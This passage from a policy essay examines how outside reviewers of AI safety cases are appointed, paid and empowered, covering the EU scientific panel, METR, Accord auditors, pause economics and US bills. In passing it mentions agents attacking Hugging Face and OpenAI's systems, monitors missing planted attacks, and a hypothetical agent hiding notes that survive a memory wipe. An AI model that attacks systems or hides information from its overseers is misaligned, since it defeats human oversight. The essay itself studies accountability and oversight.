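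In a simple version of their model, an adviser knows how risky something is, on a scale from 0 to 1. The decision-maker knows only that every level of risk is equally likely. After hearing from the adviser, the decision-maker chooses how strict to be, on the same scale. The decision-maker wants the strictness to equal the risk, but the adviser always wants it 0.1 higher. This difference is the adviser's bias.

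If the risk is *r* and the strictness is *s*, the decision-maker loses (*s* − *r*)² and the adviser loses (*s* − *r* − 0.1)², so large errors are much worse than small ones for both of them. The adviser can send any message without penalty, and the decision-maker cannot check it.

Exact reports don't work under these conditions. If the decision-maker believed them, an adviser who saw a risk of 0.5 would report 0.6. A decision-maker who expected this would subtract 0.1 from every report, so the adviser would report 0.7. This could continue until the decision-maker learned nothing from the reports.

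Vague messages can survive, because exaggerating then produces a jump too large for the adviser to want. With a bias of 0.1, the most informative equilibrium has two messages. (In an equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone.)

- If the risk is below 0.3, the adviser reports that it is low. The decision-maker chooses 0.15, the middle of that range.
- If the risk is above 0.3, the adviser reports that it is high. The decision-maker chooses 0.65, the middle of the rest.

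An adviser who sees a risk of exactly 0.3 wants a strictness of 0.4. The two available choices, 0.15 and 0.65, are both 0.25 away from this, so the adviser doesn't mind which message to send. The adviser prefers 0.15 at any lower risk and 0.65 at any higher risk, and so has no reason to lie.

A third message would not fit. In this version of the model, each range must be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, or 0.4, as with the earlier two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7. Even if the lowest of three ranges had almost no width, the other two would need widths of about 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the whole scale. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages, while a bias of 0.25 or more would make the advice worthless.

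The two messages still reduce the decision-maker's average loss from about 0.083, with no advice, to about 0.031. But the decision-maker can't distinguish a risk of 0.35 from one of 0.95, and responds to both with 0.65, which is far too strict for the first and far too lax for the second.

The decision-maker would do better to let the adviser decide. The strictness would then always be 0.1 too high, and the average loss would be only 0.01. Wouter Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) explores this possibility. This supports giving reviewers more power if their bias is small and the decision-maker knows nothing useful that they don't.

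Real reviewers may be biased in either direction. A regulator might discount warnings from safety researchers because it suspects they are too cautious, and discount reassurances from reviewers who depend on a developer's invitations because it suspects they are too lenient.

### Evidence the decision-maker can check

Crawford and Sobel's result assumes that nobody can check the messages. If a reviewer can show the decision-maker a log of an attack, the decision-maker does not have to take the reviewer's word that the attack happened. It can read the log and be as strict as it thinks the evidence justifies.

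When evidence can be checked, a decision-maker can also learn from an adviser's silence, as the economist Paul Milgrom showed in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). Suppose the adviser in the example can prove the true level of risk but is free to keep quiet. An adviser who wants more strictness will reveal a risk of 0.95, so the decision-maker will assume that a silent adviser has seen something lower. That gives an adviser who has seen 0.8 a reason to reveal it too. The same reasoning applies to each lower level of risk, so the adviser ends up revealing almost everything.

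Redaction interrupts this process because readers can't tell whether silent reviewers found nothing or aren't allowed to publish what they found. METR's November assessment of Anthropic had this problem, and a regulator who read only the public version would have been no better able to tell than outside critics such as Toby Ord. The EU panel's secure channel to the AI Office could avoid this.

Publication can also discourage exaggeration when the evidence is complete enough to check. Rival researchers, journalists and the developer's competitors all have reasons to look for mistakes. A reviewer who exaggerates may therefore lose credibility with everyone, whereas the adviser in the model could exaggerate without penalty.

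Some findings, especially forecasts of what a model might do, will always rest partly on judgement, but reviewers can still state many of them in a way others can test. If reviewers write only that "the monitoring is weak", a decision-maker has to guess how biased they are. If they instead report that the monitor missed 12 of 40 planted attacks, and supply the attacks, the AI Office or the developer can rerun the test.

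## Who appoints and pays the reviewers, and why anyone should accept their findings

A developer can check a finding from a test on 40 planted attacks by rerunning the test, but other findings depend on interviews, confidential documents or a judgement about what a model might do next year. Readers who can't check those findings need a reason to trust the reviewers.

Reviewers' independence depends on at least five things: who appoints them, who pays them, who controls their access to evidence, whether they may publish freely, and how easily someone could close them down. The table compares three kinds of reviewer, including the auditors that six AI companies promised to use when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026.

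| | EU scientific panel | METR | Auditor under the White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The European Commission, within national quotas | Nobody appoints it; each developer decides whether to let it in | The developer |
| Money | The Commission, for tasks that the AI Office requests | Donors, with free use of developers' models | The developer |
| Access | Through the AI Office | By agreement with the developer | Not specified |
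| Publication | Opinions, without confidential material | Findings, with redactions | Not specified |
| Protection from closure | The AI Act requires a panel | None in law; it needs donors and invitations | None; the Accord is voluntary |

### The panel and the office it advises

Member states had to approve the 2025 regulation that set up the EU's scientific panel, and they used that power to press for national quotas, according to Zenner's *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (2025). Each EU country, along with Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, gets between one and three members if suitable people apply. Together these countries must supply at least four-fifths of the panel, or 48 of its 60 members. The European Commission's published list includes 49 members from these countries, with at least one from every EU country.

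Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that every small country would have an expert ready for this work. He wanted the Commission to use a clause that lets it pass over a country when the panel needs other expertise. It is hard to tell from a list of names whether the quotas made the panel less skilled. But the quotas matter more here than on an ordinary committee, because members who abstain for lack of expertise count against an alert.

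Members may not work for an AI developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, and their declarations of interest are on the panel's website. People who have left a developer can serve. Miles Brundage, for example, spent seven years at OpenAI and left in 2024, according to Kahn's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). Excluding everyone like him would deprive the panel of much of the available knowledge about how developers work. Zenner thought industry ties need not be a problem if enough members had none and the panel was impartial as a group. That is sensible, but a rapporteur and two contributors may do most of the work on a task, and the Commission chooses those three in consultation with the panel's chair.

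The pay rules favour questions that the AI Office wants answered. Under the European Commission's regulation, rapporteurs and contributors earn a fee for tasks the office requests. Members can start work on a qualified alert themselves, but the regulation provides no fee for that. An expert with a full-time job elsewhere therefore has a financial reason to spend a week on the office's question about testing methods rather than on a warning the office may not want to hear.

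The AI Office also supplies the panel's secretariat, jointly with the Commission's in-house science service. The secretariat handles members' conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure, including its voting rules. Part-time experts in dozens of countries need someone to run their office, but the panel could employ its own staff, as the CCRC does. Even three or four staff of its own would let it draft an alert without relying on employees of the office it was about to warn.

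According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Act forbids panel members to seek or take instructions from anyone. During their term, the Commission can dismiss them only on limited grounds, such as a breach of the rules on independence or confidentiality. But the whole panel's term ends in mid-2028, and the Commission then decides whom to reappoint, so members who hope to stay on may defer to it without being instructed. British commissioners have somewhat more security, with terms of up to five years, but politicians help choose them too, since the King appoints them on the Prime Minister's recommendation.

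### Needing the next invitation

METR avoids the most obvious conflict of interest by taking no money from AI companies. Its funders include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the UK government's AI Security Institute, and it refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage founded to promote audits of AI developers, accepts donations from current and former employees of those companies who are not executives. AVERI can defend this more easily than METR could, because it does not plan to audit anyone itself.

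METR accepts free use of AI companies' models. It used about $400,000 worth during its six days at OpenAI, though this probably cost OpenAI less than the list price. METR can't pay salaries with free model use, but it could not have reviewed the evidence in that time without AI. A developer could therefore make the next inquiry much smaller by withdrawing free access.

Reviewers' need to be invited back probably matters more. In a footnote to its report on the Hugging Face attack, METR wrote that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting outsiders had "impacted judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process". It added that it still stood by its conclusions.

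Every sentence in a report may be accurate even if the reviewers left out something that would have changed a reader's impression.

Even a reviewer who cares only about informing the public can have a reason to leave out embarrassing findings. Suppose each inquiry gives the public 100 units of useful information, and one embarrassing paragraph accounts for ten of them. Publishing the paragraph cuts the reviewer's chance of being invited to each of the next ten inquiries from 90% to 80%. The reviewer would then do one fewer inquiry on average, and the public would lose about 100 units to gain ten, so the reviewer will leave the paragraph out. The same calculation applies to each later report, so readers may never see the embarrassing paragraphs from any of them.

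METR's experience with Anthropic suggests that the pull is weaker than in this example. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and in October Anthropic gave METR's staff far more access than before. But Anthropic is only one company, and it already published a good deal about itself. A company that METR's reviews had scared off would not have invited METR, and outsiders would not know the reviews had put it off.

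Reviewers could give each draft to a third party to publish after, say, two years, so that readers could see how much the reviewers had softened their findings. METR did a small part of this in 2025, when it reported how many of its objections to Anthropic's pilot report were gone by the final version.

### Auditors that developers choose and pay

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the one-page Accord on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

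- Internal controls monitor models during training and use, for example for help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and prevent them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
- An internal team makes sure that the controls work, and fixes problems.
- An independent external auditor assesses whether the controls are working properly.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the team and the auditor, and oversees both.

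The auditor is therefore a referral-only reviewer, and the company's own directors are the decision-maker.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed some.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up the internal team | 31 December 2026 |
| Sign up an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
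| Adopt minimum standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene the board committee, which will check whether the company is keeping to the Accord | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can meet its December deadline just by signing a contract. The companies will also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditors may have little to audit against at first. The committee may meet before any auditor has reported, and in the White House statement that CNA (2026) quotes, the companies commit only to "aim to" hold that meeting.

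Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties and no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. The Accord also leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means, what auditors should test and whether anyone outside the company will see the results. The board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems, but the Accord does not specify how. The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, so they may end up writing the standards for their own audits.

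Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that helped design its controls and agree to a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments, so her business would benefit from stricter rules, but the gap she describes is real. In January, Brundage and more than 30 co-authors proposed a scale that would help customers tell a limited audit from a full inspection. It runs from level 1, with limited access much like today's outside tests, to level 4, rigorous enough to support an international treaty.

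Some of the best evidence about auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Industrial plants there had to hire private firms to measure their pollution, and these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their measurements. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

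The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure than the strength of a safety argument. Still, the Accord requires none of these safeguards, and the six companies could adopt the main one fairly cheaply by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Finding enough auditors may be harder. Kahn reports that few people have the right mix of skills, and that the companies they would audit often lure them away with lucrative offers. An auditor who hopes for such an offer has a conflict of interest no matter who pays for the audit.

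### The closure of the Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States created a review body for major computer security failures and stopped its work within three years. The Cyber Safety Review Board began in February 2022, after an executive order from President Biden. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*, it had 20 members from government and industry. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, managed and funded it. The board could recommend changes but not order them.

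The US Cyber Safety Review Board was willing to criticise powerful companies. In a 2024 report, it blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors at Microsoft for a break-in by hackers based in China (The Hacker News, *DHS Advisory Committee Memberships*, 2025).

On 20 January 2025, the first day of Trump's second term, the department's acting secretary dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a campaign in which hackers linked to China broke into the networks of at least nine telecommunications companies, according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. Trump had been one of the targets. The order covered every committee in the department, so the board's findings were probably not the reason for it.

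The order did not formally abolish the board, and dismissed members could reapply. In February the department's nominee for deputy secretary told senators that the department planned to bring the board back "at the right time". Four Democratic senators were still asking for its return at the end of May, and the board appears not to have resumed work since. The dismissals stopped the board from finishing its findings on the telecommunications attack, so no one had to reject them.

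There were good reasons to reform the board, but the department could have let the members finish their inquiry before dismissing them. Mark Green, the Republican who then chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, defended the dismissals by arguing that new leaders should have the chance to decide the board's future. Critics had also complained that the board was not open enough about how it chose its members and the incidents it investigated.

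A government can also keep a board and fill it with friendlier people. In *DHS Axes All Advisory Committee Members* (2025), a former adviser to the Department of Homeland Security predicted that the new committees would tell the department what it wanted to hear. A change of members is harder for outsiders to notice than a closure, because the board still publishes reports.

Kemba Walden, a former acting national cyber director, told Congress two days after the dismissals that the board should be established in law and independent of the department. Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would each create a successor that also covers AI.

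| | Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act | ROOT CAUSE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat | Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat |
| Where the board would sit | Independent body | Inside CISA |
| Members | Five, whom the president would appoint and the Senate confirm | Rules on membership and conflicts of interest |
| Powers | Subpoenas and public reports, but no regulation | Reviews and recommendations, but no regulation or enforcement |

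The details of Markey's bill come from ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* and SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*. Those of the House bill come from Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. The House bill would give the board a basis in law but return it to CISA, which housed the old one. CISA lost about a third of its workforce after Trump returned to office and is now hiring hundreds of people to rebuild, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. A board that depends on CISA for staff would be affected by changes like these.

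Legal independence does not fully protect a board either. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents and can only make recommendations, had only one member for more than a year from May 2020. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chair of the NTSB, Alvin Brown, although the board's statute lists only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removing a member.

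The EU's panel is harder to abolish than the American cyber board was, because the Commission would need a change to the AI Act. The Commission could still shrink the panel, since the regulation caps membership at 60 and sets no minimum apart from the national quotas. No minister can close METR, but Anthropic could end METR's access to the company.

### Why leave the decision to someone else

Keeping reviewers and decision-makers apart helps hold the decision-makers accountable. The EU panel's 60 experts are unelected, so if they could ban models, the public would have no easy way to hold them responsible for banning a useful one or missing a dangerous one. The AI Office makes the decisions instead, and it answers for them to the Commission's leaders, who answer to the European Parliament. Developers can also challenge its decisions in court.

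Experts may also describe risks more plainly when they don't have to decide what to do about them. A specialist who sees a 10% chance that a model could disable a power grid can report that estimate. An official who must decide whether to withdraw the model also has to consider the hospitals that use it, and may be tempted to describe the risk in a way that fits the decision.

Bodies without power are also easier to create. METR needed no legislation. The ROOT CAUSE Act has sponsors from both parties, and it probably helps that its board could not fine or regulate anyone. But such bodies also tend to be easy to close. One president's executive order led to the Cyber Safety Review Board, and a memo under the next president removed all its members.

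The argument about responsibility is much weaker when the decision-maker is the developer. A company's directors answer mainly to its shareholders, and people who might be harmed by its models can't vote them out. The Accord sends the auditor's findings to a committee of those directors. A regulator could ask for the findings, but the Accord doesn't require the company to hand them over.

The most serious objection to review without power is that it can lend credibility to decisions it can't change. A company could announce that an independent auditor had examined its safeguards, keep the report private and release the model against the auditor's advice. Customers would know only that the safeguards had been audited. A review can have this effect even when everyone acts in good faith. The CCRC's two rejections of Andrew Malkinson's applications must each have made his conviction look more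 secure to outsiders, although its staff had not understood the DNA evidence.

### What people make of a review they have been through

Naomi Creutzfeldt and Ben Bradford (2016), in *Dispute Resolution Outside of Courts*, surveyed people who had recently used ombudsman services in the UK. People who thought the process had been fair were more willing to accept the decision, even after accounting for whether it had gone their way. This is encouraging for bodies that can offer little more than a careful hearing and an explanation. However, the survey can't prove that the fair process caused the acceptance, because someone who is angry about losing may remember the whole process as unfair.

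People can also accept a process that has done nothing for them. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley described an experiment in which students had to meet a target for a piece of work. Some could give their views before the experimenter set the target, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change anything still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did. The objection about credibility therefore has some experimental support, and high satisfaction among users is poor evidence that a body improves decisions.

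In *The 'Ombuds Watchers'*, Chris Gill and Naomi Creutzfeldt (2018) studied online groups of people who had complained to public service ombudsmen and then campaigned against them. Many of these campaigners believed that the ombudsmen were biased towards the public bodies they investigated. The campaigners are an unusual group, so we can infer little from them about the average complainant. But giving an ombudsman the power to issue binding orders would not address their suspicion of bias, and they would want to know who appointed the ombudsman.

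The evidence about the CCRC's applicants is thinner and comes largely from those who have spoken publicly. When the CCRC apologised to Malkinson in April 2024, about nine months after the court cleared him, he said it was hard to see sincerity in an apology that came so late. In May 2025 the House of Commons Justice Committee called the position of the CCRC's chief executive untenable, and she left that summer. Poor investigation and a slow apology did far more damage here than the CCRC's lack of power to quash convictions. Malkinson needed the CCRC to send his case to the court, which it had the power to do and twice chose not to.

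### People at risk who take no part in the review

Applicants to the CCRC or an ombudsman can put their case, send in more evidence, read the reviewers' reasons and object to them. Nobody has that role in a review of an AI safety case. The review involves a developer and reviewers, and most of the people who would suffer if the safety case were wrong don't know it exists.

The research on perceived fairness therefore applies poorly here. A survey of people who had been through METR's reviews would cover employees of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. METR would find it useful to know that developers feel fairly treated, since they decide whether to invite it back. But a developer's satisfaction with its reviewer should not reassure the public much, and people might reasonably worry if it were very high.

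Reviews of incidents can come closer to the British model, because some of the victims can be identified. Before agreeing the scope of an inquiry, reviewers could ask a victim such as Hugging Face, or the Philadelphia police, what it wanted to find out. The NTSB briefs victims' families during its investigations, though the families take no part in the analysis. OpenAI and the researchers agreed the seven questions about the Hugging Face attack between themselves. A victim might well have also asked how OpenAI had responded to the warning signs in May and June.

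A safety case concerns harm that has not happened, so reviewers can't know who will be affected and ask them. They can at least put the facts that outsiders need on the first page of their report: who chose them, what they received, what they agreed not to examine and who could remove text. The EU panel could also use its public hearings to ask groups that might be affected, such as a hospital association or a union of power workers, which failures would hurt their members most. Even then, a few organisations would be speaking for about 450 million people, most of whom had no say in choosing them.

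## Where referral is enough for AI and where it is too weak

People who might be harmed by a bad safety case have no part in its review, so they depend on whoever acts on the reviewers' findings. In British criminal appeals, reviewers refer cases to a court, whose judges may have dismissed an earlier appeal in the same case but did not bring the prosecution or gather the evidence. When reviewers refer a safety case to its developer, the developer is deciding on a claim that it wrote and holds the evidence for.

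After the attack on Hugging Face, any finding that OpenAI's test was badly designed would have gone to OpenAI itself. *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, in Tech Policy Press, points out that the company had chosen to develop the model, chosen the test's conditions and objectives, and deliberately left some safeguards off. OpenAI then wrote the incident report and decided what to change.

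Referral to the developer can work well when the developer has missed something, because developers know their systems better than anyone and can sometimes fix a fault within a day. In 2025 Anthropic corrected its pilot report because a question from METR led its staff to recheck the evidence. Referral works much less well when the developer already knows about a risk and has accepted it, because other people would bear most of the harm.

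### Sending the referral to a regulator

Suppose reviewers find that a developer's monitoring misses 30% of planted attacks. The developer probably already knew the figure and thought it tolerable. If the finding were referred to a regulator, the regulator would learn something new, and could order a fix and check whether other developers' monitoring was any better. If the law also gave the reviewers access to the evidence, they would not have to worry about whether the developer would invite them back.

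But a regulator usually knows less about the model and has to get its evidence from the developer. It may also do nothing. The EU's AI Office, for example, can close a qualified alert without giving reasons.

A government can also act too hastily. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of the month. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that by then a legal technology firm had sued and members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know the legal basis. The government can evidently halt a model already, but it had no settled procedure for deciding when to do so or for hearing the people who relied on the model.

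### Past events and present claims

An incident report usually describes an event that is over, and its lessons are usually still useful two months later. The NTSB took a year to investigate the air collision near Washington, which was reasonable for so large an inquiry. But someone must immediately preserve the logs and deal with any cause that could lead to another incident. The NTSB addressed the risk of another collision by making its first recommendations long before it finished investigating.

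A safety case often covers a model that people are already using, so if its argument is wrong, each day of review prolongs their exposure to the risk. METR's November review of Anthropic covered the models the company had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. METR judged the catastrophic risk from those models to be low, so the delay probably did little harm. If METR had found a high risk, it could have warned Anthropic sooner, but no rule set a deadline for Anthropic to respond.

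Before a model is in use, delay burdens the developer and its future customers rather than the public, which isn't yet exposed to the risk. Review by a body that can't decide is therefore safer at this stage than after release, provided that the developer waits for the review.

Some incidents also undermine a safety case. If an agent hides notes that survive a memory wipe, as in an earlier invented example, reviewers could take months to find out how it learned to. But a developer whose safety case relies on the wipe needs to decide within days whether the model can stay in use.

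### The arithmetic of delay

Eight weeks of review and two weeks for an answer make 70 days. Suppose the safety claim is wrong, and the model has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm on any day. The chance of serious harm during the wait is then 1 − 0.999^70, or about 6.8%.

The table shows how this changes with the length of the wait and the daily risk.

| Wait | 0.01% a day | 0.1% a day | 1% a day |
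|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 14 days | 0.1% | 1.4% | 13% |
| 70 days | 0.7% | 6.8% | 51% |
| 180 days | 1.8% | 16.5% | 84% |

All these figures assume the claim is wrong. If it has a 20% chance of being wrong, the 6.8% falls to about 1.4%.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Pausing the model would remove the risk during the review, but it costs something even if the claim is sound. Let *p* be the probability that the claim is unsound, *h* the daily chance of serious harm if it is, *L* the loss from that harm, and *c* the daily cost of pausing. Another day of use has an expected loss of *p* × *h* × *L*, and another day of pausing costs *c*. A pause is therefore worth its cost when

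*p* × *h* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *p* is 20%, *h* is 0.1% and *L* is $5 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a day, so a pause that costs $500,000 a day is worthwhile. If the other numbers stay the same, the pause is worthwhile whenever *p*, the probability that the claim is unsound, is above 10%.

| Case | *p* | *h* | *L* | Expected loss per day of use | Cost per day of pause | Pause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
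| Starting case | 20% | 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 million | $500,000 | Yes |
| Better safety case | 5% | 0.1% | $5 billion | $250,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Rarer harm | 20% | 0.01% | $5 billion | $100,000 | $500,000 | No |
| Very popular model | 20% | 0.1% | $5 billion | $1 million | $20 million | No |
| Very popular model, far worse harm | 20% | 0.1% | $200 billion | $40 million | $20 million | Yes |

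In the starting case, four pauses out of five would be false alarms. One hundred 70-day pauses would cost $3.5 billion, including $2.8 billion for pausing models whose safety claims were sound, and would prevent an expected $6.8 billion of harm. But false alarms can do further damage if customers switch to a less safe model or officials take the next warning less seriously. If that damage came to $50 million per false alarm, the total cost would rise to $7.5 billion, more than the expected harm prevented.

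A pause therefore needs stronger evidence than an ordinary referral, which takes only the decision-maker's time to examine. Pausing only part of what a model does is often better. If disabling one risky feature of the very popular model cost $200,000 a day and removed 80% of the risk, it would prevent $800,000 of expected loss a day, so it would be worthwhile even though a full pause is not.

By the same arithmetic, a developer may be the wrong decision-maker. Suppose that in the starting case it would bear the whole $500,000 daily cost of pausing but pay for only a tenth of any damage. Its expected loss from another day of use is then $100,000, so it will keep the model running, although pausing would be better overall. This can happen even when the people deciding are honest and have the right figures. A regulator may be biased the other way, since the public is more likely to blame it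 for a disaster it allowed than for benefits people never received.

Nobody can measure *h* well for a new kind of model, so a calculation like this can't settle a real case, but it can show a developer and its reviewers where they disagree. They might agree that a claim is 20% likely to be unsound and still differ a hundredfold in their estimates of the daily chance of harm.

### Three proposals in the United States

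Three American proposals would give outside reviewers a legal right to evidence, but they differ in what could happen after a finding.

Senator Ed Markey's proposed Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations would be a referral-only body that could subpoena evidence and would publish its recommendations. According to ExecutiveGov, it would also study near-misses, weaknesses that many systems share and failures of government oversight, and run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near-misses.

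Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, argued for subpoenas before this year's incidents, when lawmakers were considering the future of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The Washington Times (2024) quotes his argument that a board investigating complex incidents needs them because companies may have a profit motive to protect information. Subpoenas would improve the board's report, but a company could hand over every document and still not follow the recommendations.

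Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed a federal investigator for serious AI incidents. They wrote in The Guardian in September that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the Hugging Face incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. Their investigator could compel documents and testimony, hire people able to examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* also quotes the limits they would accept to protect developers, including clear triggers for opening an investigation and a requirement to confine it to the incident.

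That last limit could exclude related events. An investigation confined to the attack on Hugging Face might have left out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems the following week. An investigator needs to be able to widen the scope as evidence comes in, at least to events with the same cause.

The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is the only one that would regularly test developers' safety claims before anything goes wrong. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The sponsors want one national standard that concentrates on the largest developers and leaves smaller companies alone, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports.

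Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the biggest developers would each have to hire a verifier with a licence from the Commerce Department. The verifier could see unredacted records and would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. An ordinary report would follow this timetable:

1. On day 0, the verifier sends the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time.
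2. By day 14, the developer tells the verifier in writing what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. By day 30, the developer sends the department a summary that includes this opinion, and publishes the original report with any redactions.

If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend all or part of the model's development or use, even inside the company. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final order up to 90. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making a new finding.

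The developer would choose its verifier, as companies choose their auditors under the White House Accord. To partly make up for this, the bill would take away a verifier's licence if a model it approved turned out to lack adequate precautions. The verifier would keep its licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems, though it may also tempt them to pad their reports with minor warnings to protect themselves.

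The most serious objection is that nothing obliges the Secretary to act after a referral, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post from the Canary Institute. The 72-hour duty also covers the verifiers of only about five companies, according to the same post. The bill requires a written decision if the Secretary issues an order, but not if the Secretary ignores the warning.

Another objection in the post is that the bill gives the government no power to investigate incident reports. This is true for smaller developers but overstated for the largest ones, because the department could order a new assessment after an incident, and the verifier would have a right to the records it needed.

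A verifier's recommendations are harder to enforce when the problem is less urgent. The bill sets the same high threshold for a catastrophe as California's law, for example more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. If a verifier finds a developer's precautions inadequate but sees no imminent catastrophe, the Secretary can't use an emergency order to enforce the verifier's recommendations. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix inadequate precautions early.

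An eight-week review would not finish before a 45-day provisional order lapsed, so the Secretary might have to justify a final order with incomplete evidence. The first regular report also might not come until about two years after the bill became law. The department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, developers would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire a verifier, and the report could come another six months later.

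| Proposal | Access to evidence | What could follow a finding | Status in early December 2026 | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markey's board | Subpoenas | Public recommendations | Senate bill | Companies could ignore the recommendations |
| Arnold and Llerena's investigator | Power to compel documents and testimony | A report, if it followed the NTSB model | Proposal in a newspaper | Keeping to one incident could exclude related events |
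| FRONTIER Act verifiers | Legal right to unredacted records | Referral to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model | House bill; one sponsor is revising it | The Secretary need not act, and the power covers only imminent catastrophes |

The FRONTIER Act's effect on state laws may decide whether it passes. The July version would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in incident reporting, outside audits and the disclosure of catastrophic risks. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democratic sponsor, lists California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act among that version's targets. In November Trahan released a new outline that would let stronger state laws survive, but she did not release the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

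The bill's lead Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January have to start again. Democrats will then control the House committee with main responsibility for this one (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

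A separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government broader power to stop models by letting the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. But it covers systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began in a test of an unreleased model. The bill with the most direct shutdown power might therefore not cover the incident that prompted much of this legislation.

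### Designs between referral and a veto

Lawmakers could strengthen a referral-only body without letting it stop a model. The simplest way is to set a date for reviewers to publish their findings, whether or not the developer has answered. Security researchers often do this with software flaws, and 90 days is a common limit. A developer could agree to the same rule with METR without any new law. Publication would then be the default, so reviewers would have less reason to soften a finding to get permission to release it.

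Ninety days is too long to wait when a model in use has a serious fault. If the daily risk of serious harm is 0.1%, the chance of such harm is 8.6% over ninety days and 1.4% over two weeks. Reviewers may need to withhold details that would help attackers, but they can publish their conclusion and the developer's failure to answer. The main weakness of this design is that the model keeps running unless publicity leads someone to act.

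Automatic escalation sends a serious finding to a regulator without requiring the developer's consent, as in the FRONTIER Act's 72-hour referral. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would add a further escalation from the Commerce Department to congressional leaders.

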